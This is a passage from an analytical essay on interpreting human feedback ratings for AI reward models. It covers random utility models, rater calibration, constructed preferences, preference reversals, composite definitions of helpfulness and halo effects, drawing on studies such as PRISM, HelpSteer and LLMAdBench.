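The two ε terms also have the same spread, so in this model a long technical answer is no harder to judge than a one-line reply. The spread sets the unit of the scores. If the spread doubled, a score difference of 1.1 would produce a choice share of about 63% instead of 75%.

The Gumbel shape of the noise matters least. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that each noise distribution leads to its own training objective, but their predictions for pairwise choices are close. Suppose a rater picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds multiply (3 to 1 times 3 to 1 is 9 to 1), so the rater should pick A over C 90% of the time. Thurstone's normal curve gives 91%. Under either model, two of the percentages determine the third, so the data can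 prove the model wrong.

### Why inconsistent answers are compatible with a preference

In a random utility model, some reversals are expected even when a rater's preference is stable, so a reversed choice doesn't show that the rater had no preference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out that the noise term allows a person to respond differently when the same pair comes up again. A rater who picks A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, with a strength of 1.1 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

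If this rater judges the pair twice, the two choices will differ 37.5% of the time, which is the chance of A then B plus the chance of B then A. So even raters with stable preferences will sometimes reverse themselves in retest studies. The model predicts many reversals when the rater only slightly prefers one response and few when the preference is strong. If raters reversed themselves just as often on the question about the South African president as on the goldfish poems, that would be much stronger evidence against this view than a high overall rate of reversals.

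Measuring one person's weak preference takes many judgments, however. After 100 independent repetitions, the 95% margin of error around 1.1 is still about ±0.45. Developers usually get one judgment of a pair from each rater, so they can estimate scores only by assuming that different raters, or similar answers, have enough in common to substitute for the repetitions. Thurstone also used many judges in place of repeated judgments by one, and thought this safe as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the samples.

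### Raters who use the scale differently

When simple noise doesn't fit, defenders of this view can add terms for the rater and the item. If raters give scores from 0 to 100, the model for rater *j* and answer *i* might be

$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j\, r_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji}$$

The offset β is the rater's severity or leniency, and the slope α is how far apart the rater scores good and bad answers. Two raters can agree about which answers are better and still give different numbers. In pairwise choices the offset cancels, because it raises both answers equally, but a similar slope can represent how consistently someone chooses. If answer A scores 1.1 higher than answer B, a rater with a slope of 2 picks A 90% of the time, and a rater with a slope of 0.5 picks it 63% of the time.

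Ratings can also depend on the item being rated. Raters may give high marks to any answer to a particular prompt, and an ambiguous answer may need a larger noise term than a clear one. Psychometricians have estimated such effects since the Rasch model of 1960, and a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene estimates each observer's error rates.

The difficulty is that many raters give only a few ratings, so their own offsets and slopes are unreliable. *Partial pooling* combines each rater's estimate with the average for all raters. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

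$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

where τ² is how much raters truly differ and *V* is the sampling error in that rater's estimate. The error shrinks as ratings accumulate, so the weight moves towards 1.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied this to PRISM, the dataset with the question about the South African president. Raj trained a reward model on 21,474 comparisons from 1,113 participants, and it correctly predicted 64% of the choices of 278 other participants. Raj then took 1,394 participants who had each given at least six scores on a 0–100 scale, and fitted a separate line for each to predict their scores from the reward model's output. With Raj's estimates of the variances, the weight on a rater's own offset is about 0.56 after 6 ratings and 0.97 after 144.

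The table gives the typical error, in points out of 100, when predicting scores that Raj had held back from the fitting.

| Method | Error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Reward model without calibration | 27.13 |
| One line for all raters | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with partial pooling | 23.33 |

Partial pooling reduced the error by 8.58% compared with fitting one line for everyone. When Raj fitted the lines on earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, the reduction was still 7.55%, so the differences between raters lasted at least as long as the data collection. The method also reduced error by 9.66% on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people gave 15,000 ratings of how harmful AI outputs are.

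These results support the claim that raters have stable habits, but most of the gain has little to do with what they prefer. Adjusting only the offsets gave a gain of 7.46%, out of 8.58% in total. This gain comes from knowing which raters tend to give high marks, and Raj found that it appears even after shuffling the reward model's scores so that they carry no information about the answers. Adjusting the slopes added only about one percentage point, though that part did depend on real scores.

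The calibration also didn't change the predicted choices. The model ranked 68.34% of the test pairs correctly both before and after it, because a rising straight line keeps two answers in the same order. Rating predictions got worse for 28.1% of raters, and with only about three ratings per person, the method did worse than using a single line for everyone.

Raj also derived a formula that uses a small pilot sample to forecast the gain. It was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four datasets. On MultiPref, where raters used a five-point preference scale, it predicted a gain of 17.96%, but the actual gain was 0.47%. Raj attributes the error to the assumption that the variation is normally distributed, which does not suit such a scale.

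### What a reliability of 0.975 measures

Defenders of this view can also point to high reliability in pooled data. For *LLMAdBench* (September 2026), Ai, Liu and colleagues asked people where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's answer. They made four versions of each of 258 conversations, with the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it, or after it. Raters compared every pair of versions on six questions, including which they preferred overall, and could declare a tie. They did this once with the ads marked as sponsored and once with no label, producing 18,576 judgments.

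For overall preference, Ai and colleagues report a split-half reliability of 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it. They randomly divided the conversations into two halves and fitted a Bradley–Terry model with ties to each half. Each fit produced four scores, one per position, which add up to 1. They correlated the two sets of scores and adjusted the correlation upwards because each fit used only half the data. The reported figures are averages over 100 such splits. Without the adjustment, the correlations would be about 0.95 and 0.93.

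So the figures show that a different sample of conversations would probably produce much the same scores for the four positions. They don't show that a rater would repeat a choice, since the dataset has only one judgment per pair and question. They also don't show that other raters would agree, because the researchers split the conversations and not the raters, and one person's judgments could fall in both halves. (The paper gives the number of raters as 12 in one place and lists 32 and 30 for the two conditions in another.)

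Averages this stable can come from individual choices that are hard to predict, because each half contains 774 comparisons, enough for much of the noise to cancel. Ai and colleagues trained a language model on the judgments to predict whether a new overall preference would be for one version, the other, or a tie. It was right only 53.6% of the time with the label and 59.1% without it. A better model might predict more of them, but the reliability of the four scores doesn't guarantee any level of consistency in individual judgments.

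Raters scored the late position highest without a label, at 0.352 against 0.281 for the end, but scored the end highest with the label, at 0.364 against 0.252. Random clicking would not produce such a reliable reversal. A stable preference against interruptions by obvious advertising would, but so would a shared reaction to the word "Sponsored".

### Biases that all raters share

Reliability measures can't distinguish a preference from a bias that every rater shares. If each choice depends on a preference, a shared bias and individual noise, then averaging across raters removes only the noise, and the bias appears in both halves however the raters are split.

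In the LLMAdBench interface, raters gave their overall preference last, after answering which version was less disruptive and which was less manipulative. If those earlier questions made raters care more about disruption than they otherwise would, the effect would be present throughout the data, and the reliability could still be 0.975.

Defenders reply that researchers can model a bias as a covariate. Ai and colleagues did so for the order of presentation. Leaving ties aside, their model is

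$$\log\frac{P(\text{A chosen})}{P(\text{B chosen})} = \log v_A - \log v_B + \delta$$

where *v* is the strength of a position and δ is any advantage from being shown as version A, on the left. Because the researchers randomized the order, each position appeared on both sides, and the model could separate liking the late position from liking the left side of the screen. The raters had little such bias in any case. When they didn't declare a tie, they chose the left version about 51% of the time.

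The reply works well for the order of the answers, because a developer can vary it and nobody thinks that being on the left makes an answer better. It works less well for length. A developer can add a term for the difference in length and find that raters favor longer answers, but the model fits equally well whether the developer calls this a bias or part of the preference. Some raters may be fooled by length, while others want the extra detail. The developer can't tell from the raters' choices alone whether to subtract the effect, because that depends on what the ratings are supposed to measure.

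Covariates also can't account for conditions that are the same for every rater. Every rater in LLMAdBench saw the six questions in one study with one interface, so no statistical adjustment can recover what they would have preferred if the overall question had come first. Finding that out would require running the study again with the questions in a different order.

### Whether the model can still be wrong

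A random utility model with enough extra terms can fit many patterns of choice. McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in the 1990s that a mixture of simple choice models, each representing a different subgroup of people, can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as desired. If researchers add another subgroup or covariate whenever the model fits poorly, a good fit is no longer evidence that anyone has a stable preference.

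Even a mixture of raters with different stable rankings can't explain every pattern of ratings. Suppose raters choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among the known violations of the Bradley–Terry model and says they arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. A mixture can produce this cycle, although a single score per answer can't. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices, so under any mixture the three percentages can add up to at most 200%, and here they add up to 180%. If each were 75%, the total would be 225%, and no mixture of stable rankings could explain it.

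Developers often lack the data to use this flexibility responsibly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also reports a proof that identifying the different types of rater in a pool requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices. A developer who has only anonymous pairwise choices can assume that stable subgroups exist but can't identify them.

Thurstone claimed less for his own scale than this view requires. He called it "at best an artificial construct" and defined it as whatever spacing of the samples makes a judge's variation follow the normal curve. He still thought the definition could fail, since the spacing calculated from the variation in one sample should match the spacing calculated from another. His law can therefore be tested against the pattern of judgments without assuming that excellence exists somewhere in the judge's mind.

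The same standard applies to the extra terms in a model of human feedback. If a model uses a single coefficient for presentation order in every comparison, each answer still has one score, and that score still predicts choices between answers that nobody has compared. The model then amounts to a claim about a preference that persists across orders. But suppose the ranking of the answers changes whenever the question is reworded, so a developer has to estimate new scores for each wording. The model will fit every wording, but the scores from one will no longer predict choices under another, and the ratings give no reason to treat one set of scores as the rater's real preference.

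## The view that raters form their preferences while answering

A rater whose choices change with a question's wording may have had no settled preference before reading it. Political scientists came to this idea in the 1960s after asking people the same survey questions several times, and psychologists did so a few years later after asking people for the same judgment in two different ways.

### Non-attitudes

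Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, analyzed interviews conducted with the same American adults over four years, usually at intervals of about two years. On a typical policy question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

One question was about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. People's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third just as accurately as their answers in the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second interview should have been the better predictor. Converse concluded that a minority had fixed opinions on the question and everyone else answered at random. He later called these random answers *non-attitudes*.

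Suppose a share *s* of people have fixed opinions and the rest flip a coin. The share who take the same side twice is then

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

which equals 65% when *s* is 30%. A quarter of the coin-flippers will also take the same side in all three interviews by luck. They make up 17.5% of the public, and their answers look just as steady as those of people with real opinions.

The same data fit a more conventional explanation. If everyone has a fixed opinion, and each interview adds new error because the question is vague, answers in the first interview will again predict those in the third as well as answers in the second do. Several later critics of Converse argued that attitudes are stable in this way. Converse's best evidence against this explanation comes from people who had brought up a topic themselves elsewhere in the interview. Their answers on that topic were much more stable,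 although they heard the same question as everyone else, so vague wording can't be the whole explanation.

### Preference reversals

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found an inconsistency that random error can't explain. In their first experiment, 173 students chose between pairs of imaginary bets. One pair was a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the two bets pay almost the same ($3.95 and $3.94).

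After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets again, one at a time. They imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it, but many students didn't. The table gives the results for six pairs of bets.

| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
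| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Of the 173 students, 127 reversed themselves every time they had chosen a safe bet. Reversals in the other direction were rare. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and these ratings were as high when they later reversed themselves as when they didn't.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could produce this pattern. They assumed that a student's true preference is the same in both tasks, and that it favors the safe bet with probability *p*. They also assumed that students sometimes report the opposite by mistake, with a separate error rate for each task. To fit the data, *p*(1 − *p*) would have to be 0.295, which is impossible because its maximum is 0.25.

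In another experiment, 14 students played the bets for money and gave each answer three times. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with one who chose the safe bet all three times. He priced it at 400 points every time, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Because his answers were consistent within each task, repeating either one would not have exposed the contradiction between his choices and his prices. Someone with his final prices could buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, sell that for 400, and be 150 points poorer with no bet to play. The researchers explained this kind of loss to several of the students whose choices contradicted their prices. Most of the 11 they interviewed eventually changed an answer, but two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

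Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people use a different method for each task. When they set a price, they start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the chance of losing. When they choose, they have no such starting point and pay more attention to the odds. Later experiments support this. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reports that reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things such as movie passes, which are harder to convert into a price.

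About two-thirds of the reversals in one later study came from long shots that people priced above the sum they would have chosen over the bet. Slovic points out that calling this "overpricing" only describes how prices differ from choices. It doesn't show, as a defender of stable preferences could argue, that the choices are the true preferences and the prices are biased.

### Constructed preferences

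Slovic concludes that people often construct preferences when asked for them, instead of recalling ones they already have. He draws on Payne, Bettman and Johnson's *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), whose decision maker changes methods to suit the task. Such a person may start from a convenient number and adjust it, ignore whatever the options have in common, or decide by the most important attribute alone. The method depends on the task's complexity, the time available, and the form the answer has to take.

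In one of Slovic's examples, people compared two highway safety programs. When asked to choose, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programs with one figure missing and filled in a value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives. People seem to favor the attribute that is easiest to defend when they choose, while filling in a value forces them to work out a trade-off. Similarly, raters who choose between two chatbot answers might give accuracy more weight than raters who score each answer from 0 to 100.

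Slovic applies this account to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgery and environmental policies. It doesn't imply that people have no settled preferences.

### Answers as samples of considerations

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, propose that people form survey answers from *considerations*, which are reasons for favoring one side of an issue. Most people have considerations on both sides of most issues. When an interviewer asks a question, some of these come to mind, partly by chance and partly because of what the person has recently thought about, and the person answers with the average of those. Someone in a hurry may think of only one. Zaller developed the theory further in a book published the same year.

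A teacher in Zaller and Feldman's study strongly favored more government spending in May, citing a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher may have had the same mix of views in both months and thought of a different part of it each time. Zaller and Feldman reject both the idea that such a person has no opinion and the idea that the person has one true opinion that the survey measured badly.

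The same mechanism could explain why earlier questions affect the answers to later ones. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States when they were asked about that first. The share was 73% among people who had first answered a question about letting American reporters into Russia, probably because that question brought fairness to mind.

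Zaller and Feldman tested the theory by asking people what they were thinking about as they answered. When everything a person mentioned in two interviews favored the same side, the person gave the same answer both times in 87% to 96% of cases, depending on the issue. When the remarks were evenly split, 50% to 59% gave the same answer, though this group had only 7 to 11 people per issue. The balance of remarks in a single interview hardly predicted who would change their answer. People like the teacher were often unaware of any conflict while answering, so asking raters how sure they are might not identify those who would answer differently next month.

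The correlation between people's remarks and their answers averaged about 0.70 when they explained their answers afterwards, but about 0.40 when they listed their thoughts first. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the gap to coding errors. Some of the later remarks may also have been after-the-fact justifications.

### A rater with four considerations

Suppose a rater compares two answers about treating a sprained ankle. Answer A is more accurate, gives an example and has a kinder tone, while answer B is shorter. One of these four considerations comes to mind at random, and the rater picks the answer it favors. If all four are equally likely, A wins 75% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1.1 between the answers' Bradley–Terry scores.

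The developer then adds a question just before the overall choice, asking which answer is shorter. Length now comes to mind half the time, and the other considerations one sixth of the time each:

$$P(\text{A}) = \tfrac{1}{6}+\tfrac{1}{6}+\tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The score difference falls from 1.1 to 0, although neither answer has changed.

More thought helps only if the sample of considerations is balanced. If the rater draws three considerations, with repeats allowed, and picks the response that most of them favor, A's share rises from 75% to 84% on the original form but stays at 50% on the new one. If the added question brought length to mind 60% of the time, three draws would lower A's share from 40% to 35%.

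Choices alone can show whether this rater is constructing preferences or has random utilities only if the form changes. While the form stays the same, the two accounts predict the same choices, because each consideration ranks the answers. Drawing a consideration at random therefore amounts to drawing a ranking at random, which is all that the most general random utility model assumes.

A model with one fixed score per answer can't represent this change. If half of the choices come from each form, it will fit a share of 62.5% for A, which is wrong for both forms. Adding a slope for how consistently a rater chooses doesn't help much, even if the slope can vary with the form. The model gives 50% only when the slope is 0, and it then predicts 50% for every other pair too. But on either form, the rater in the example will always pick an answer that is better on all four considerations. A share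 of 40% for A would be even harder to fit, since it requires a negative slope.

A more flexible model gives each feature a weight that depends on the form, *z*:

$$r_A - r_B = \sum_k w_k(z)\,(x_{Ak}-x_{Bk})$$

Here *x*_Ak is how well answer A does on feature *k*. Slovic describes similar models that he developed with Tversky and Sattath, in which the trade-offs between attributes depend on the type of response. The model above can fit both 75% and 50%, and can also predict choices between new answers on either form. To estimate it, the developer has to suspect that the added question matters, assign raters to the two forms at random, and fit a separate set of weights for each. The weights from these two forms won't predict choices on a third form that asks about tone instead.

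### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. They object to random utility models because the same 75% could come from a rater with no preference, or from a feature of the screen that the language model should not learn about. They therefore distinguish four types of response and recommend a different treatment for each.

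| Type | How the answer arises | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to enter something | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference from whatever stands out at the time | Improve the elicitation and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The measurement fails, for example because the rater misreads the task | Fix the task or screen the raters |
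| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude or taste, which may not be fully settled | Train on it and represent disagreement |

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, predict what people do, and fit their related attitudes. They treat erratic scores for a routine greeting as non-attitudes. A neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" can seem balanced or evasive, and a rater who scores it differently on two occasions is probably constructing a preference each time. A middling score for a reply that only repeats the prompt suggests that the rater didn't read it.

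Non-attitudes are hard to distinguish from constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues say that the two overlap and that the content of the item distinguishes them. Their finding that all the inconsistent ratings of generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from how they define the term. Asking raters what came to mind would be a more independent check, because raters with a constructed preference should be able to name more considerations than raters with a non-attitude.

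But raters' explanations are not very reliable either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. They didn't notice the swap in 91% of these cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. Wu regards this as evidence that raters construct their preferences, but it is better evidence that people can explain a choice they never made. The original choice was already complete and the page didn't show the other answer, so people may simply have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they picked.

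### Why a constructed preference is not a formative construct

"Constructed" describes how a person arrives at an answer, whereas "formative" describes what the developer's construct consists of.

A reflective model can fit a preference that a rater constructs on the spot. Suppose a rater comes to like one goldfish poem while reading it, then answers three questions about which poem is better. The new preference causes all three answers, so they are reflective indicators of it even if it doesn't last. Zaller and Feldman similarly treat survey answers as reliable indicators of the considerations on a person's mind at that moment. They doubt only that those considerations amount to a lasting attitude.

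A formative construct can also consist of entirely stable preferences. The share of raters who choose a poem is a composite even if each rater's taste in poetry has stayed the same for decades.

Evidence that raters construct their preferences while answering counts against the assumption of a stable preference, but it doesn't establish that human feedback is formative. In Zaller and Feldman's theory, thoughts in the rater's head produce the answer, whereas in a formative model the recorded answers produce or define the construct. The two ideas are easy to confuse because both involve parts that make up a whole.

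### Whether practice and feedback reveal a stable preference

The main reply to this research is that the experiments test people before they have worked out what they want. The economist Charles Plott called this the *discovered preference hypothesis* in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Plott had reason to take preference reversals seriously, because he and David Grether had run experiments in 1979 designed to discredit the finding as it applied to economics, and the reversals appeared anyway.

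*Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) attributes to Plott the hypothesis that everyone has coherent preferences, but that biases can affect their choices in unfamiliar tasks. On this hypothesis, with enough experience and incentive, people's choices come to reflect the preferences they had all along. The ankle rater would eventually learn how much length matters to them, and the added question would stop affecting their choice.

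The evidence is mixed on whether experience makes people's choices consistent. Slovic reports that two teams of economists eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Sugden and his colleagues gave people repeated, paid experience of similar tasks, sometimes in markets, and found that other violations of standard choice theory often persisted.

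Even where reversals disappear, people may not have discovered a preference they already had, because they can avoid a penalty for inconsistency by changing either their prices or their choices. A stronger test would start people on different versions of a task and then give them all the same practice. The starting version should stop affecting their answers if they are discovering a preference, but it may have a lasting effect if they are constructing one.

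Daniel Kahneman objected in 1996 that whenever people behaved irrationally, Plott assumed they were rational underneath. In later emails to Sugden, Kahneman took a position between the two. He thought people often recognize one of their conflicting answers as closer to what they really want, for instance the one they gave when they were calm and had time to think. In other cases, when he showed people their conflicting answers, they had no idea which to prefer. Developers could show raters their answers on two versions of a form and ask which they stand by.

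Raters make many comparisons, but they usually see new pairs each time and learn little about what followed from their choices. Any feedback they get tends to be about whether they are applying the developer's standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, lists calibration tasks and periodic audits as remedies for raters whose labels drift over time. These can make raters more consistent, but a rater who has learned to give the expected answer hasn't necessarily learned anything about their own preferences.

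Some tasks give raters better feedback. A rater can run two computer programs to see which one crashes, or look up the South African president. But in such cases the developer could often check the answer without asking for a preference. A rater comparing the goldfish poems may develop firmer tastes by reading more light verse, but nothing happens later to show that a choice was a mistake. Advice on a sprained ankle does have consequences, but usually for a stranger whom the rater never hears from.

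People who use a chatbot for their own purposes come closer to Plott's conditions, because they find out whether the recipe worked or the ankle got better. But if they rate the answer as soon as they have read it, they don't yet know the outcome. Asking them to rate it again a week later would be a fairer test of his hypothesis.

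## The view that feedback is a construct of its own

A developer can use ratings without assuming that they reveal a preference, whether lasting or formed on the spot. The developer might define helpfulness as a composite of attributes such as correctness, coherence and length, or as whatever a certain panel of raters approves under certain instructions.

### Helpfulness as a sum of attributes

The best-known data on the composite version come from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had about 200 American raters score some 37,000 chatbot answers from 0 to 4 for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and also for overall helpfulness. They then used the four attributes to predict helpfulness in a regression with the same form as the formative equation for job satisfaction:

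$$\text{helpfulness} = b_0 + b_1\,\text{correctness} + b_2\,\text{coherence} + b_3\,\text{complexity} + b_4\,\text{verbosity} + \zeta$$

Correctness alone correlated with rated helpfulness at 0.8525, so it accounted for 72.7% of the variance. All four attributes together accounted for 73.0%. The other three added only about 0.3 percentage points, which is weak evidence that helpfulness has four ingredients.

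The definitions of correctness and helpfulness also overlap. An answer earned full marks for correctness if it followed the prompt and left out nothing necessary, and full marks for helpfulness if it fit the spirit of the prompt. Some of the correlation therefore probably comes from raters answering nearly the same question twice.

One of the examples that Wang and colleagues gave their raters doesn't fit a weighted sum. The prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and one answer just repeats the passage's first sentence. The example ratings for that answer are 4 for coherence and 0 for helpfulness. Coherence seems to count only if the answer does the task, but a weighted sum gives credit for it either way.

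Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) built a successor dataset, *HelpSteer2*, using answers from stronger models and at least three raters per answer instead of one. The correlations with helpfulness changed considerably.

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The researchers' explanation is that correctness mattered more because nearly all the newer answers were coherent (the average score was 3.64 out of 4). This can happen without any change in what raters value. For example, if helpfulness is the sum of correctness and coherence, and these two are uncorrelated and vary equally, each correlates with helpfulness at 0.71. If better models then halve the standard deviation of coherence, its correlation falls to 0.45 and that of correctness rises to 0.89, even though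 helpfulness is still the sum of the two.

Wang and colleagues also clarified the guidelines during the project, kept the three ratings of each answer that agreed most, and excluded about half of all ratings in total. These steps probably also strengthened the correlation with correctness, so the figures don't directly show the raters' own weights.

### Features that predict choices in seven datasets

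HelpSteer's raters could score only the attributes on the form. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), the feature most strongly associated with ratings was length, which the study's survey of raters' priorities had not covered.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, avoid this problem by finding the features automatically. They turn each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences, which is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features. It has 32 features for each dataset, and about four are active for a typical pair of answers.

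A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words, such as "uses emojis". A second model checks the description on 300 other pairs. Finally, the researchers estimate how each feature relates to raters' choices:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)}}$$

Here *z* is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β is the effect of interest. On average, the features together achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

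The seven datasets are PRISM, votes from Arena, choices by Reddit users, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture, and Community Alignment, for which one model wrote four answers to each prompt that were meant to express diverse values. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so correctness could not dominate as it did in HelpSteer. The table shows how much each feature raised or lowered an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, after controlling for length.

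| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

All the datasets shared some preferences, such as those for direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Most others were specific to one dataset, and several reversed between datasets. For example, flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. If "quality" is a composite of such features, their weights differ between datasets, and some change sign.

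The datasets also differ in which preferences they could reveal. The raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to have conversations about values. But the PRISM answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while the Community Alignment answers differed more in content. Movva and colleagues call the features that vary between the answers in a pair *measurable preferences*, and those that predict raters' choices *expressed preferences*. If both answers always have the same tone, the choices can't show whether raters care about tone.

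Even a large effect may not mean what its label suggests. Community Alignment's raters penalized responses that brought up sustainability, probably because it was irrelevant rather than because they were hostile to environmentalism. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the prompt, and 75% of the raters described themselves as center or left-leaning.

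Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that any of the features cause the choices. But they found that 60.4% of raters' written explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. This is only modest evidence that the features are close to raters' reasons, because people can also explain choices they never made.

### The halo effect

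A regression of helpfulness on its attributes seems to show which attributes raters add up to reach a verdict. The scores could also come from a halo effect, in which raters reach the verdict first and it shapes how they score the attributes. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) credits the psychologist Edward Thorndike with defining the halo effect in 1920.

The two explanations can produce identical data. Suppose accuracy and clarity scores each correlate with the overall score at 0.7, and with each other at 0.49. In one explanation, the rater judges accuracy and clarity separately and gives each a weight of 0.47, and other influences account for 34% of the variance in the overall score. In the other, the rater forms an overall impression, reports it exactly as the overall score, and lets it affect both attribute scores with a loading of 0.7, so the attributes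 again correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. In both cases, a regression of the overall score on the two attributes gives each a weight of 0.47 and explains 66% of the variance, however many ratings the developer collects.

An experiment can distinguish between the two explanations. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as less relevant. They also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although the researchers had told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly formed a poor opinion of the answer and then expected to find errors in it.

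In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority. Compared with the researchers' own checks, raters missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) similarly uses the halo effect to explain why people confuse fluent writing with truthful writing. Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality, but say it is hard to tell which causes which. They had different people score quality, errors and assertiveness, so one person's mood can't explain the correlation, though different people can still get the same first impression from the same confident paragraph.

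The halo effect doesn't always overwhelm separate judgments. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared two answers. All seven found A warmer and B more direct, but three preferred A overall and four preferred B. If their overall preferences had strongly influenced their other judgments, the two groups should have disagreed about warmth or directness. They seem to have noticed the same attributes and weighed them differently. This is a single case, and answer A was cut off in the source data. "Warm" is also a more neutral description than "accurate", so a halo may affect it less.

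Weights also differ between raters in larger samples. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, although the group as a whole strongly prefers lists. Applying the average weights to everyone would get these raters' preference wrong.

AI judges may be worse than people at judging attributes separately. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), human scores for the coherence and consistency of summaries correlated at 0.315, while GPT-4's correlated at 0.979 when it gave all its scores in one reply. Newer models may do better, but a rubric with many criteria adds little to a single question if the judge gives nearly the same score on all of them.

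### Causes of a verdict and parts of a definition

Suppose a developer corrects a factual error in an answer, changes nothing else, and the overall rating goes up. This would show that accuracy affects the rating, but not that helpfulness is a composite. The rating could still be a fallible judgment about something else, such as how much the answer would help the person who asked.

Helpfulness is a composite only if a developer defines it as a particular weighted sum of attributes such as correctness and coherence. The definition matters when a rater gives an answer full marks for both attributes but a 1 for helpfulness. If the attributes only cause the helpfulness rating, the rater may have noticed something they don't cover, such as that a correct recipe requires an oven the user doesn't have. If the attributes define helpfulness, the 1 is an arithmetic error, and the developer could drop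 the helpfulness question and calculate the score from the other ratings. The developer would also choose the weights, so it would be irrelevant that a regression explains 73% of the variance.

NVIDIA's researchers never treated helpfulness as a composite of the other attributes. They always asked raters about it separately, and in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) told raters that the overall score should account for the other attributes and for "any other relevant quality consideration not captured yet". This instruction leaves room for the residual ζ, which a composite doesn't have. So the HelpSteer data may show which attributes influence raters, but they don't support the claim that helpfulness consists of those attributes.

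A rubric with fixed weights does define a composite, so Edwards's comparison with double-barreled questions applies to its total score.

### Approval by a panel under instructions

The other version of this view doesn't mention attributes. A developer chooses a panel of *n* raters and a set of instructions *I*, and defines the quality of answer A relative to answer B as

$$Q(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j(A,B;\,I)$$

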